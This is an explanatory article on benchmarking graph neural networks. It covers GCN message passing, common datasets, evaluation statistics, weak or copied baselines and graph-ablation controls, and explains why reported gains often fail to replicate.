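# Benchmarking graph neural networks on many datasets: why reported gains often fail to replicate

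## What a graph benchmark result is, and what it means for one to fail to replicate

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, such as papers, atoms or products, and edges that join pairs of them, such as citations, chemical bonds or joint purchases. For each node, the network computes a vector, or list of numbers, from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. A final step turns the vectors into predictions. Researchers have used GNNs to search for new antibiotics and to forecast the weather. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these two successes with the poor state of the field's benchmarks.

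A benchmark is a public dataset with known answers and a rule for scoring predictions against them. People who propose a new graph neural network usually run it on a handful of benchmarks and list its scores in a table beside those of earlier methods. These results are self-reported, because the people who publish them also proposed the winning method. In an independent benchmark, people who proposed none of the methods run the comparison. These re-runs have often found a smaller gain than the self-reported one, no gain, or a different winner. Judging them requires some knowledge of what goes into each score.

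### Message passing, worked by hand

Cora, a small citation network, shows the parts of a typical dataset. Its 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and its 5,429 edges are citations. Each paper has a label, one of seven machine learning topics, and a feature vector whose 1,433 entries record which words the paper contains.

Most GNNs process such a graph by message passing. In each layer the network collects, for every node, the current vectors of its neighbours, merges them, and uses the outcome to update the node's own vector. The best-known version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. For a node $v$ the update is

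$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\Big[c_{vv}\,h_v^{(l-1)} + \sum_{u \sim v} c_{uv}\,h_u^{(l-1)}\Big]\,W^{(l)}\Big), \qquad c_{uv} = 1/\sqrt{\hat d_u\,\hat d_v}.$$

$h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $l$, and layer 0 is the input features. The sum runs over the neighbours $u$ of $v$, and the coefficient $c_{uv}$ sets how much each one counts. $\hat d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$ plus one, since the formula treats each node as a neighbour of itself. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

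Take a paper $v$ with two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, and suppose the features record only two words, "neuron" and "gene". Paper $v$ contains only the first, so its vector is (1, 0). Paper $a$ contains both, (1, 1), and $b$ only the second, (0, 1). Suppose too that $a$ has two neighbours in all, while $b$ is a much-cited paper with eleven. The counts $\hat d$ are then 3 for $v$, 3 for $a$ and 12 for $b$. That gives a coefficient of 1/√(3·3) = 1/3 for $v$ itself, the same for $a$, and 1/√(12·3) = 1/6 for $b$. The much-cited paper counts half as much as the other, which stops hubs from swamping their neighbours. The weighted sum is

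1/3 · (1, 0) + 1/3 · (1, 1) + 1/6 · (0, 1) = (2/3, 1/2).

Let $W$ have the rows (3, −3) and (2, 6). Multiplying gives (2/3 · 3 + 1/2 · 2, −2/3 · 3 + 1/2 · 6) = (3, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. With the same weights and no edges, the result for $v$ would be (3, −3), which ReLU turns into (3, 0), so the 1 in second place comes entirely from the neighbours.

Kipf and Welling stacked two of these layers, so each prediction draws on papers up to two citations away. In matrix form, the network is $Z = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)})$, where $X$ contains all the features, $\hat A$ contains the coefficients computed above, and softmax turns each node's outputs into class probabilities.

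Other early models differ mainly in how they combine the neighbours' vectors. GraphSAGE, introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), can average them and apply separate weights to the node's own vector. GAT weights each neighbour by a learned function of the two nodes' vectors. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2024) groups these two with GCN as classic GNNs, and the term also fits GIN, a simple model common in graph classification.

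Averaging over neighbours helps when linked nodes tend to share a label, a tendency called homophily. Papers that cite each other, for example, tend to share a topic. Heterophily is the opposite tendency, for linked nodes to have different labels. In the heterophilous dataset Roman-Empire, the nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, and the edges join words that follow one another or depend on one another grammatically. Luo and colleagues cite several experiments in which an ordinary GCN did well on heterophilous graphs, although researchers had long assumed that classic GNNs must fail on them.

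### No edges, or all pairs

A GNN's score means little alone, so it is usually compared with the scores of two structure-agnostic baselines, which are models that use the node features but not the edges. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) updates each node from its own vector only, $h_v^{(l)} = \sigma(h_v^{(l-1)} W^{(l)})$, which is the GCN formula without the edges. DeepSets treats the nodes of a graph as an unordered set. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks*, Dwivedi, Joshi and colleagues (2020) run an MLP on their datasets to check whether the task needs the graph.

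Using the graph apparently improves accuracy on Cora. Kipf and Welling measured 55.1% for an MLP, which ignores the graph, and 81.5% for their GCN. The size of the gap depends on how well the MLP is tuned, though. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) measured 58.2% for an MLP after a hyperparameter search, but they used different data splits.

A graph transformer instead lets every node use information from every other node. It computes an attention weight for each pair of nodes from their two vectors, then replaces each node's vector with a weighted mixture of all the nodes' vectors. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) formally describes a transformer as message passing on a graph with an edge between every pair of nodes. Because this kind of attention ignores the graph's real edges, designers add information about them through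 positional encodings. *Benchmarking Positional Encodings for GNNs and Graph Transformers* (2024) explains that these are extra features that describe a node's position in the graph, or labels on pairs of nodes, such as the length of the shortest path between them.

Global attention compares every pair of nodes, so its computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. The product network ogbn-products has about 2.4 million nodes and 62 million edges, but about six trillion ordered pairs of nodes. Many designs therefore combine message passing between neighbours with some form of global attention, and according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), much of the practical value of graph transformers has come from these hybrids.

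Neither message-passing GNNs nor graph transformers lead on every dataset. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected results from 885 papers and identified which kind of model holds the best published score on each dataset that at least five papers use. Message-passing GNNs led on 47.2% of these datasets and graph transformers on 39.1%. These shares use the scores as originally published, so they reflect any unevenness in the original comparisons.

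### Tasks and datasets

In node classification, the task is to predict a label for each node, such as the topic of a paper in Cora. In graph classification, each example is a whole graph. *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection that includes ENZYMES, where each graph represents an enzyme and its nodes are helices, sheets and turns. Edges join pieces that are neighbours along the protein chain or close in space, and the task is to predict which of six classes of reaction the enzyme catalyses. In link prediction, the task is to predict which edges are missing or will appear. In ogbl-collab, for example, the model must predict future collaborations between scientists from past ones.

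Benchmarks also differ in the data available during training. Cora is one partly labelled graph, and a GCN trains on all its features and citations, including those of the test papers, but without the test labels. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016) calls this setting transductive. In the inductive setting, the model must handle examples that were absent from training. Graph classification is normally inductive, since the test molecules or proteins are new graphs. Node classification can be either. Hamilton and colleagues built GraphSAGE for the inductive case and tested it on protein networks that were not used in training.

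The table gives the sizes of some common datasets. Those whose names begin with "ogb" come from the Open Graph Benchmark, which Hu, Fey and colleagues assembled because the older datasets were small (*Open Graph Benchmark*, 2020). The average sizes for MUTAG and ENZYMES are from *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025).

| Dataset | Content | Task | Graphs | Nodes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
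| MUTAG | molecules | graph classification | 188 | 17.9 on average | 2 |
| ENZYMES | proteins | graph classification | 600 | 32.6 on average | 6 |
| ogbg-molhiv | molecules | graph classification | 41,127 | 25.5 on average | 2 |
| Cora | citations | node classification | 1 | 2,708 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | citations | node classification | 1 | 3,327 | 6 |
| PubMed | citations | node classification | 1 | 19,717 | 3 |
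| ogbn-products | joint purchases | node classification | 1 | 2,449,029 | 47 |
| ogbl-collab | co-authorship | link prediction | 1 | 235,868 | – |

A dataset's name and an accuracy percentage convey little on their own, as MUTAG shows. The task is to predict whether a compound causes mutations in a bacterium, and *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, reports 125 compounds that do and 63 that do not. A program that always answers "yes" is right 66.5% of the time, so a score of 75% is less impressive than it looks. The same survey reports an average of 26 atoms per compound, while the table lists 17.9 nodes. The difference is probably due to hydrogen atoms. Morris and colleagues note that some versions of molecular datasets include them as nodes and others leave them out.

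### From a dataset to a score

To get a score, researchers first divide the data into three parts, a division called the split. They use the training data to adjust the model's weights and the validation data to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the number of layers, the learning rate or the dropout rate (the share of values that training randomly switches off to prevent memorising). Choosing a configuration this way is called model selection. The test data should be used only once, at the end, for model assessment, which estimates how well the chosen configuration does on data that influenced none of the choices.

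For Cora, Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all, validated on 500 and tested on 1,000. The remaining 1,068 papers contributed features and citations but no labels. They tuned three settings on Cora, choosing a dropout rate of 0.5, 16 hidden units and a penalty on large weights of strength 0.0005, and reused these values for CiteSeer and PubMed without retuning. Their tuning budget, meaning the set and number of configurations they tried, was modest.

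Scores on the training, validation and test data can differ widely. On ogbn-products, Hu and colleagues measured 94.1% for GraphSAGE on the training data, 92.2% on the validation data and 78.5% on the test data. They had split the products by sales rank, with the most popular 8% for training, the next 2% for validation and the rest for testing, so the test products differ in kind from those the model learned on. Reporting the validation score as a test score would have overstated the result by almost 14 points.

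Results also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights and dropout is random. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Runs with the same seed, code and machine should be identical, while changing the seed usually changes the result slightly and occasionally changes it a lot. Shchur and colleagues ran GAT 2,000 times on a network of photographic products from Amazon. In 138 of those runs, training started from bad weights and accuracy stayed below 40%, though GAT's median accuracy was close to that of the other GNNs.

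### How to read 81.5 ± 1.3

Shchur and colleagues report a result of 81.5 ± 1.3 for GCN on Cora. The first number is the mean test accuracy in percent, and the second is the standard deviation, which measures how far single runs scatter around the mean. Both are calculated over 100 random splits, with 20 sets of initial weights for each split. If the scatter were bell-shaped, about two-thirds of the runs would fall between 80.2 and 82.8. Shchur and colleagues warn that it is not, and their result for GAT on the Amazon network, 85.7 ± 20.3, shows this because the upper end of that range is above 100%.

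Other tables use ± for other quantities. Kipf and Welling also reported 81.5 for GCN on Cora, but theirs is the mean of 100 runs on one split, so it doesn't show how the result would change with a different choice of 140 training papers. For ten random splits they reported 80.1 ± 0.5. This ± is a standard error, which measures how precisely the runs determine the mean and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. The standard deviation is therefore 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6, so the entry with the smaller ± comes from runs that were, if anything, more scattered.

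Morris and colleagues avoid ambiguity about the ± by printing two standard deviations. For example, they report 50.8 ± 1.4 ± 7.1 on ENZYMES for an older method, a graph kernel that compares graphs by their local patterns. They divided the 600 enzymes into ten parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this ten times. The 1.4 is the standard deviation across the ten repetitions, each already an average over ten parts, and the 7.1 is the standard deviation across all 100 single tests. A single test covers only 60 enzymes, so the accuracy of a method that is right half the time would vary by about 6.5 points from luck alone. Two papers could run the same experiment and seem to have very different precision if one printed only the first value and the other only the second.

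To interpret a ± value, a reader has to know whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error, whether seeds, splits or both varied between runs, and how many runs there were. Hu and colleagues used ten seeds, Luo and colleagues used five, and Dwivedi and colleagues used four.

### How three citation networks became the default

The scores above often come from Cora for historical reasons. The dataset comes from a collection of more than 50,000 computer science papers that McCallum and colleagues published in 2000, according to *CITE* (2025), and the version in common use is a small extract. In 2016, Yang and colleagues used it, along with CiteSeer and PubMed, to test a method named Planetoid. For each dataset, they made a single random draw of 20 labelled papers per class and 1,000 test papers. Kipf and Welling adopted this split, added the 500 validation papers, and copied the scores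 of Planetoid and most of the other competing methods from the Planetoid paper.

Copying scores was reasonable and saved work, but it also gave every later researcher a reason to keep the same fixed split, because copied scores are comparable only as long as nobody changes the data. Shchur and colleagues blame the habit of repeating earlier set-ups "since they are perceived as standard". *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compares Cora to MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits that students have long used to try out image classifiers. *A Sparse Low-Rank Biclique Decomposition for Graphs* (November 2026) still lists the three networks as standard datasets for node classification, although Dwivedi and colleagues had found by 2020 that nearly all GNNs score the same on Cora and CiteSeer, within statistical error.

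### Three ways a result can fail

Researchers do not agree on what "replicate" means. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data produces it again, and replicable if it holds on different data. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions from six contexts, finds them incompatible, and notes that the Association for Computing Machinery once swapped its definitions of the two terms. For benchmark tables, it is more useful to ask whether the score, the order of the methods, or the margin over the baseline fails to recur.

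A benchmark result most plainly fails to replicate when other people run the method and cannot reach the published number. The seed may have been lucky, or the paper may leave out a detail of the training. Sometimes the number was never a test score. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues point out that the first re-evaluation of graph classification found researchers reporting validation results. GCN's result on Cora did replicate. Shchur and colleagues got the same 81.5% accuracy as Kipf and Welling, using different splits and their own code.

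The ranking of methods can change even when every score is sound. In Shchur and colleagues' table, GAT scores 81.8 on Cora, GCN 81.5 and MoNet 81.3, each with a standard deviation of 1.3. Differences this small can reverse for almost any reason, and the order of the three did change when the experimenters drew another split. Such a change is weak evidence against any one method, but much stronger evidence against the original ranking and against printing the top method in bold.

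A new method's lead can disappear even when its own published score replicates. The graph transformer SGFormer had a published accuracy of 84.50 on Cora, 2.9 points above GCN's 81.60. Luo and colleagues retrained both models and searched the same range of common settings for each, including depth, width and dropout. SGFormer scored 84.82, slightly above its published result, and GCN scored 85.10. The remaining gap of 0.28 is far smaller than the standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.67, so the two are level. The tuned GCN is arguably no longer the small network of 2016, but SGFormer had the same choices of depth, width and normalisation, so its published lead came from a weak GCN score rather than from attention.

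## Check the baseline numbers against the published record

SGFormer's lead over GCN on Cora came from a GCN score that was too low. Readers can check for this problem without training anything. For each older method in a new results table, they can look up the scores others have published for it on the same dataset and split. If one of those scores is clearly better, the new method's margin shrinks by the difference and may disappear.

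### How old scores get into new tables

Researchers get baseline scores either by running the older methods or, as Kipf and Welling mostly did, by copying scores from earlier papers. Copying is sound when the set-ups match. For example, *Deep Constraint-based Propagation in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) tests a new model on the ENZYMES splits of Dwivedi and colleagues, which divide the data ten ways, each with 480 enzymes for training, 60 for validation and 60 for testing. It copies the competitors' scores from the same benchmark, including 65.83% for GCN, and names the source in the table's caption. A reader can trace each number and see that every model was tested on the same enzymes.

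Papers sometimes reuse baseline scores without naming the source. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, compared the papers on KCoT and LLaGA, two methods that use large language models to classify nodes that carry text. In the node-classification part of one KCoT table, all 32 baseline scores are identical to scores in the older LLaGA paper. KCoT's developers wrote that they had adopted LLaGA's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that the numbers came from there. The scores may well be valid, since both papers use the same split, but a reader would take them for 32 new measurements that confirm the old ones.

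Even scores on the same split may not be comparable. On LLaGA's split of PubMed, the KCoT paper reports 94.23% for a method called GraphGPT, while the RGLM paper reports 81.76%. The 12.5-point gap may come from the inputs, because RGLM's evaluation script encodes the node texts with a particular language model that the KCoT experiments may not have used. Each number may be right for its own set-up, but a new method's gain over GraphGPT will look 12.5 points larger if its paper copies the lower one. Podstawski advises researchers to mark copied numbers, and to copy them only when splits, features and tuning match.

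Baseline scores also go out of date. PCQM4Mv2 is a large collection of small molecules on which models predict an energy gap, and lower error is better. For years, people who proposed graph transformers compared them with GINE, a version of GIN that also uses edge features, using an error of 0.1195 from the leaderboard of a 2021 competition. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues enlarged GINE from 3.8 to 22.7 million parameters, retuned it in under 200 GPU-hours and reached 0.0913. The best transformer in their comparison still leads with an error of 0.0832, but by 0.008 instead of 0.036. The team did not retune the transformers, which might also improve.

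### The ENZYMES record

Published scores for one method can change a lot over time, as they have on ENZYMES. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues plotted the accuracies reported on this dataset over twelve years. Older graph kernels reached about 52%, and early GNNs often exceeded 60%, even simple ones built on GCN. But in 2023 and 2024, several papers reported less than 30% for similar GCN-based networks. Guessing among the six classes gives about 17%.

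Two of the low scores come from papers on rewiring, which adds edges to a graph so that information from distant nodes arrives more easily. *FoSR* (Karhadkar, Banerjee and Montúfar, 2022) proposed one rewiring method, and *Locality-Aware Graph-Rewiring in GNNs* (2023) proposed another, LASER. Both papers report a score for a plain GCN without added edges.

| Source | Plain GCN on ENZYMES | Meaning of the ± |
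|---|---|---|
| Dwivedi and colleagues | 65.83 ± 4.61 | standard deviation over ten test parts |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | 27.67 ± 1.16 | 95% confidence interval from 100 runs |
| *Locality-Aware Graph-Rewiring in GNNs* | 28.73 ± 5.30 | standard deviation over 25 random splits |

Dwivedi and colleagues got 64.83% when they repeated the experiment with other seeds, so the high score was not due to a lucky choice of seeds. The two low scores have more similar spreads than their ± values suggest. A 95% interval of ±1.16 from 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 5.9, close to the 5.3 in the row below.

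Bechler-Speicher and colleagues attribute some of the spread to a change in evaluation method. Older papers used ten-fold cross-validation, while many newer ones use repeated random splits, which give noisier results. This doesn't explain a loss of half the accuracy, which they attribute to poor training settings. They cite the LASER experiments, which stopped training after 100 epochs (passes through the training data), too few for a dataset this small.

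The low scores matter for the claims based on them. Karhadkar and colleagues tried 24 combinations of network and rewiring on ENZYMES, and the best reached 54.95%. Dwivedi and colleagues had measured 55.83% with an MLP, which uses no edges. The splits differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a study of where to add edges needs a network that benefits from edges.

Such tables can be defended because, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues acknowledge, each paper applies the same set-up to all the methods it compares. LASER's rise from 28.73% to 34.33% therefore comes from a fair comparison between two networks after 100 epochs. But it is weak evidence that rewiring would help a GCN that already scores 65%, which is what matters to someone choosing a method.

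Later papers reuse the weak numbers. *Spectral Graph Pruning Against Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2024) proposes further ways to choose edges and copies FoSR's scores for ENZYMES and MUTAG. For a GCN on ENZYMES, it reports 25.06% with FoSR and 27.39% with its own best variant, a gain of more than two points. The table omits the GCN without rewiring, which scores 27.67% in the FoSR paper, slightly above the new best variant. The ± on the copied FoSR score also fell from 0.994 to 0.50. Dividing a 95% interval by 1.96 gives a standard error of about that size, but the new table does not label it as one.

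The same paper also gives a reason to rerun baselines. Three other datasets have no node features, so the experimenters had to create some and run FoSR themselves. On COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks, FoSR with a GCN scored 33.8% in the original FoSR paper and 80.3% in the new run. By comparison, the new paper's largest reported gain over FoSR with a GCN is about seven points, on a set of film collaboration networks.

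### How common weak baselines are

Ritzert measured this across the field with the leaderboard study of November 2026. Ritzert followed references and citations from a few seed papers to find peer-reviewed papers on graph learning whose source files were on the preprint server arXiv. Language models then filtered the papers for relevance by title and abstract, listed each paper's datasets, picked out the tables with results, and copied the scores for each dataset. They skipped ablations, which are variants of a method with a part removed or changed, and special set-ups such as training on only a few examples. On 15 October 2026 the database held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers.

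Copying numbers correctly was easier than deciding which rows to include. When six language models read the same ten papers, their numbers differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 pairwise comparisons, excluding one chemistry dataset with inconsistent units. In a manual check of ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the pipeline found only 63.9% of the results it should have found.

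Ritzert then asked whether another paper had already recorded a significantly better value for the same method on the same dataset. Where both papers gave a standard deviation, the answer came from Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

Here $m$ is the mean score, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of runs. Suppose a new paper gives GCN 70 ± 1.5 and an older one gives it 72 ± 1.5. With four runs each, $t$ is 1.89, below the 2.45 needed for significance at the 5% level. With ten runs each, $t$ is 2.98 and the threshold falls to 2.10, so the difference is significant. Because the result depends on the number of runs, Ritzert had a language model search the papers for it, and assumed four runs where the number was unavailable. Where only one paper gave a standard deviation, Ritzert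 checked whether the other score fell outside the 95% confidence interval. Where neither did, Ritzert counted any difference as significant.

By this standard, 67.1% of the papers analysed include at least one result for which a significantly better value was already published when the paper appeared. Among individual results, the share is 16.8%, or 24.8% if better values published later also count. The share of papers is higher because a paper can report many results. If each result had an independent 16.8% chance of being outdated, a paper with six comparable results would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one outdated result.

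The problem is worse on some datasets than on others. Ritzert found baselines drastically below known values in 45% of the tables for Amazon-ratings, a heterophilous graph of products, and in 37% of those for Peptides-struct, a set of molecules. Rates are lower for the Open Graph Benchmark, and Ritzert attributes this to its public leaderboard, where anyone can look up the best score. The benchmark's fixed splits and common scoring code probably help too, since they leave fewer ways for two scores to differ.

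The highest rate for individual results, 29.6%, is on Actor, one of the small heterophilic graphs that researchers adopted before newer ones such as Roman-Empire. These old graphs remain popular. They were the second most used of the five groups of datasets whose use Ritzert plotted, with results in 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used at least one group. Their baselines need particular care because even a plain MLP is strong on them. In 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell, another of these graphs, the best known MLP beats every other kind of method in the paper.

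### How much of the lead was missing

A significant difference can still be too small to matter. To measure severity, Ritzert computed how much of a baseline's distance from the best known score disappears when its best recorded value replaces the one in the paper:

$$\frac{|\text{Paper}(x) - \text{Corpus}(x)|}{|\text{Paper}(x) - \text{SOTA}|}.$$

Paper($x$) is the score the paper gives for method $x$, Corpus($x$) is the best value in the database for the same method, and SOTA ("state of the art") is the best value for any method on that dataset. Suppose a paper gives a baseline 70, the record for that baseline is 78, and the best known score is 80. The ratio is (78 − 70)/(80 − 70) = 0.8. A new method that scores 80 seems to lead the baseline by ten points, but it leads the baseline's best recorded score by only two. The formula also works for errors. For GINE on PCQM4Mv2, with the retuned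 0.0913 as the record and 0.0832 as the best score, it gives 0.0282/0.0363, or 0.78.

In 38.5% of the cases where a better value existed, the ratio was at least one half. The share ranged from 26.2% on citation networks to 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark, whose tasks are meant to require information from distant nodes. Many ratios there equal exactly 1 because a simple GCN holds the best score on Peptides-struct, while the benchmark's creators had published a much weaker GCN score. For example, *Locality-Aware Graph-Rewiring in GNNs* reports an error on Peptides-struct of 0.3496 for GCN and 0.3043 for LASER. LASER appears to cut the error by 13%, but that GCN result is much worse than the best one on record.

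The ratio overstates the problem when all methods score nearly the same. If a paper reports 84.0 for a baseline whose published record is 84.4, and the best known score is 84.6, the ratio is 0.67 even though the reported score is only 0.4 points too low. On Cora, scores vary by much more than that depending on the split. A large ratio is therefore better evidence of a problem on Peptides-struct, where the methods' scores are far apart, than on the citation networks.

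### How far to trust the record

The best of many published scores is biased upwards, because picking the highest score also selects for luck. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with programs that guess 20 coin flips. One such program has a 0.0002 chance of getting at least 18 right, but among 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one does so is 0.18. The effect is weaker for real classifiers that share a test set, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The paper also cites new test sets for two image benchmarks, on which accuracy fell by around 10% but the order of the best methods stayed the same.

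Some baselines on the leaderboard therefore look out of date although nobody trained them badly. Suppose ten other papers ran the same method equally well, with many runs each, so that the scores differ only by chance. A single comparison would wrongly flag the new paper's score as too low 2.5% of the time. With ten comparisons, the chance that at least one older score is significantly better is about 14%, not far below the 16.8% that Ritzert found. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole figure, because most methods probably have fewer than ten comparable reports on a dataset and the threshold is stricter with four runs. But Ritzert didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and false alarms inflate the share of papers flagged more than the share of results flagged. If a paper has 20 comparable baselines, none of them weak, and each gets one fair test, the chance of at least one false alarm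 is still 40%.

The rules for missing information can make the test stricter or more lenient. Assuming four runs is cautious if there were ten, but too lenient if there were three, the number Bechler-Speicher and colleagues used. Counting every difference as significant when neither paper gives a standard deviation is also too lenient, and about one paper in five still gives none. Treating the ±1.16 in the FoSR paper as a standard deviation over 100 runs would make GCN's score seem about five times more precise than it is.

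Incompatible protocols are a more serious risk. *Spectral Graph Pruning Against Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* gives 87.22% for a plain GCN on Cora, almost six points above the familiar 81.5%, but that GCN trained on 60% of the papers instead of 140. A database that merged the two set-ups would wrongly mark every correct 81.5% as out of date. Ritzert acknowledges that some merging happens, and tries to limit it by giving the language model the expected task, metric and split, and by removing outliers. The 99.2% extraction accuracy does not show how much merging remains, because Ritzert calculated it after removing rows already known to be incompatible.

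The same name can also refer to different models. Ritzert treats all results under the name GCN as the same method, but leaves open whether a GCN may have skip connections or positional encodings. On Roman-Empire, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues measured 44.41% for a bare GCN, while the dataset's creators had published 73.69% for a GCN with extra layers between the message-passing steps. Whether the bare GCN is too weak a baseline depends on what the new method contains. If the new method also has the extra layers, the fair comparison is with the GCN that scored 73.69%.

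These objections weaken the leaderboard's percentages more than they weaken the large individual cases. Luck does not explain the gap between 28% and 65% on ENZYMES, and several papers agree on the higher level. A baseline level that several independent papers reach under the same protocol is therefore safer to rely on than the single highest score. Podstawski used the highest score that each of three papers gives for any method based on a language model, which is a demanding standard for one fixed baseline. Even so, a method that needs little compute and spreads known labels and corrections along the edges came within three points of that score, or exceeded it, on 15 of 24 tasks. The published score was significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks that allowed a test, so many of the published gains were real, though often small.

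The check can also miss weak baselines. The extraction pipeline overlooks more than a third of the results it should find, and some of those are probably better scores for methods whose baseline numbers now seem up to date. Even a perfect pipeline could not find a score that nobody had produced yet. Before the 2025 re-run, anyone who looked up GINE on PCQM4Mv2 would have found 0.1195 and concluded that the transformer papers had quoted it correctly.

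## Test whether the dataset needs the graph

Even with correct baseline scores, a comparison can fail if the dataset does not test the claim being made. People who propose a new GNN usually claim that it uses the edges better. If an MLP, which does not use the edges, scores as well as the best GNNs on a dataset, results on that dataset cannot support this claim. Differences between GNNs there probably come from depth, normalisation, tuning or luck.

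### Removing and replacing the edges

The simplest test is to train a baseline that ignores graph structure, an MLP for node tasks or DeepSets for whole graphs, and tune it as carefully as the GNNs. Researchers can also keep the GNN and change its input edges.

Removing every edge turns a GCN into an MLP, but it also stops nodes from exchanging information. This exchange can help a network even when the edges carry no useful information, because it lets the layers combine several nodes' vectors before the final sum. A second control therefore replaces the real edges with uninformative ones, such as those of a regular graph, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. With four neighbours per node, every GCN coefficient is 1/5, so each layer averages a node with four arbitrary others.

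Neither the MLP control nor the random-edge control is enough alone. Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2025), in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, measured 88.85% for a GCN on PubMed and 88.65% for an MLP. When they gave the GCN the same number of edges placed at random, it fell to 67.07%. Anyone who ran only the random-edge control would conclude that the citations add 22 points, when the GCN has no measurable lead over a model without them. A GCN always averages features across neighbors, so wrong edges blur good features. The damage varies by dataset. On GossipCop, a set of fake-news graphs, *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) reports that GNNs stayed above 90% after random rewiring. With the real edges, the best GNN reached 96.06% and an MLP 93.87%.

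*No Metric to Rule Them All* turns these controls into a general procedure for graph classification. It compares the original dataset with five altered versions. Three change the edges by removing them all, connecting every pair of nodes, or placing edges at random. Two change the features by giving each node a unique identifier or random values. The experimenters tuned GCN, GAT and GIN separately on each version because settings chosen for the real graph may work poorly on an empty one. They then ran the best model for each version 100 times and compared the full score distributions using a permutation test at the 1% level, corrected for multiple comparisons.

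If both the edges and the features matter to the task, the original version should beat all five others. That happened on only three of 13 datasets: COLLAB, NCI1 (a set of small molecules) and ogbg-molhiv. On five other datasets, neither the real edges nor the real features gave the expected advantage. Random edges gave better results than the real ones on DD, a set of proteins, and removing the edges gave better results than keeping them on ENZYMES.

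### How far a tuned MLP gets

In *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024; journal version 2026) applied the simplest test to seven popular node classification datasets: Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, two networks of products bought together on Amazon, and two co-author networks. They tuned the MLP with Bayesian sweeps, which use earlier results to choose the next configuration. All their experiments together took about 4,000 GPU-hours.

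The table shows six of the seven datasets. The first three columns of scores are accuracies in percent. Katsman and colleagues copied the older MLP scores and the GCN scores from earlier papers. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which they tuned both models themselves while adding features in steps. It compares the models when they had most or all of the features.

| Dataset | MLP, older score | MLP, tuned | GCN, copied | Both tuned by Katsman and colleagues |
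|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers | 44.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 | GCN ahead by almost 6 points |
| Amazon Photo | 69.6 | 88.0 | 91.2 | much smaller gap than with few features |
| Coauthor CS | 88.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 | MLP ahead |
| Coauthor Physics | 88.9 | 94.8 | 92.8 | level |
| PubMed | 74.2 | 86.8 | 78.8 | level |
| Cora | 61.6 | 69.4 | 81.3 | GCN ahead by 15–20 points |

On Coauthor Physics, the tuned MLP beat all but one of the graph methods. Katsman and colleagues conclude that the graph helps little on five of the seven datasets, while GNNs keep a clear lead on the other two, Cora and CiteSeer. Ritzert's leaderboard supports this for PubMed and both co-author networks, where many papers report no method that beats the best known MLP.

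The copied scores make the MLP look better than it is, however. One of them is Shchur and colleagues' mean for GAT on Amazon Photo, which failed runs had lowered. The GCN scores on the citation networks match those from the standard split, but the paper doesn't state which split the MLP used. On PubMed the standard split has only 60 labelled papers, and it would be very surprising for an MLP to beat a GCN by eight points there. The MLP probably had a larger training set.

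The last column is better evidence because the same people tuned both models. In that column, the MLP's lead on PubMed and Coauthor Physics shrinks to a tie, and the tie on Amazon Computers becomes a lead for the GCN. The general finding holds on at most four of the seven datasets, and Amazon Computers looks more useful than it does in the headline table.

That experiment also suggests that the MLP catches up because features and edges both predict the label, so a model with enough of one needs less of the other. With only 100 of the 767 features of Amazon Computers, the GCN was already above 85% and led the MLP by more than 30 points. Adding features helped the GCN little and the MLP a great deal. Katsman and colleagues describe this as graph information leaking into the features, which is a stronger claim, because features can predict the same labels as edges without encoding which nodes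 are linked.

They recommend Cora and three social networks as better benchmarks. The task on the social networks is link prediction, scored by ROC-AUC, the percent chance that a model ranks a random true link above a random false one. Guessing gives 50. A tuned MLP scored between 50.3 and 60.1 on the three networks, and a GCN scored between 82.8 and 90.6. These gaps are large partly because the models are predicting the graph's own edges, so they do not show that a node classification task on the same networks would need the graph.

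### A fixed graph in place of the real one

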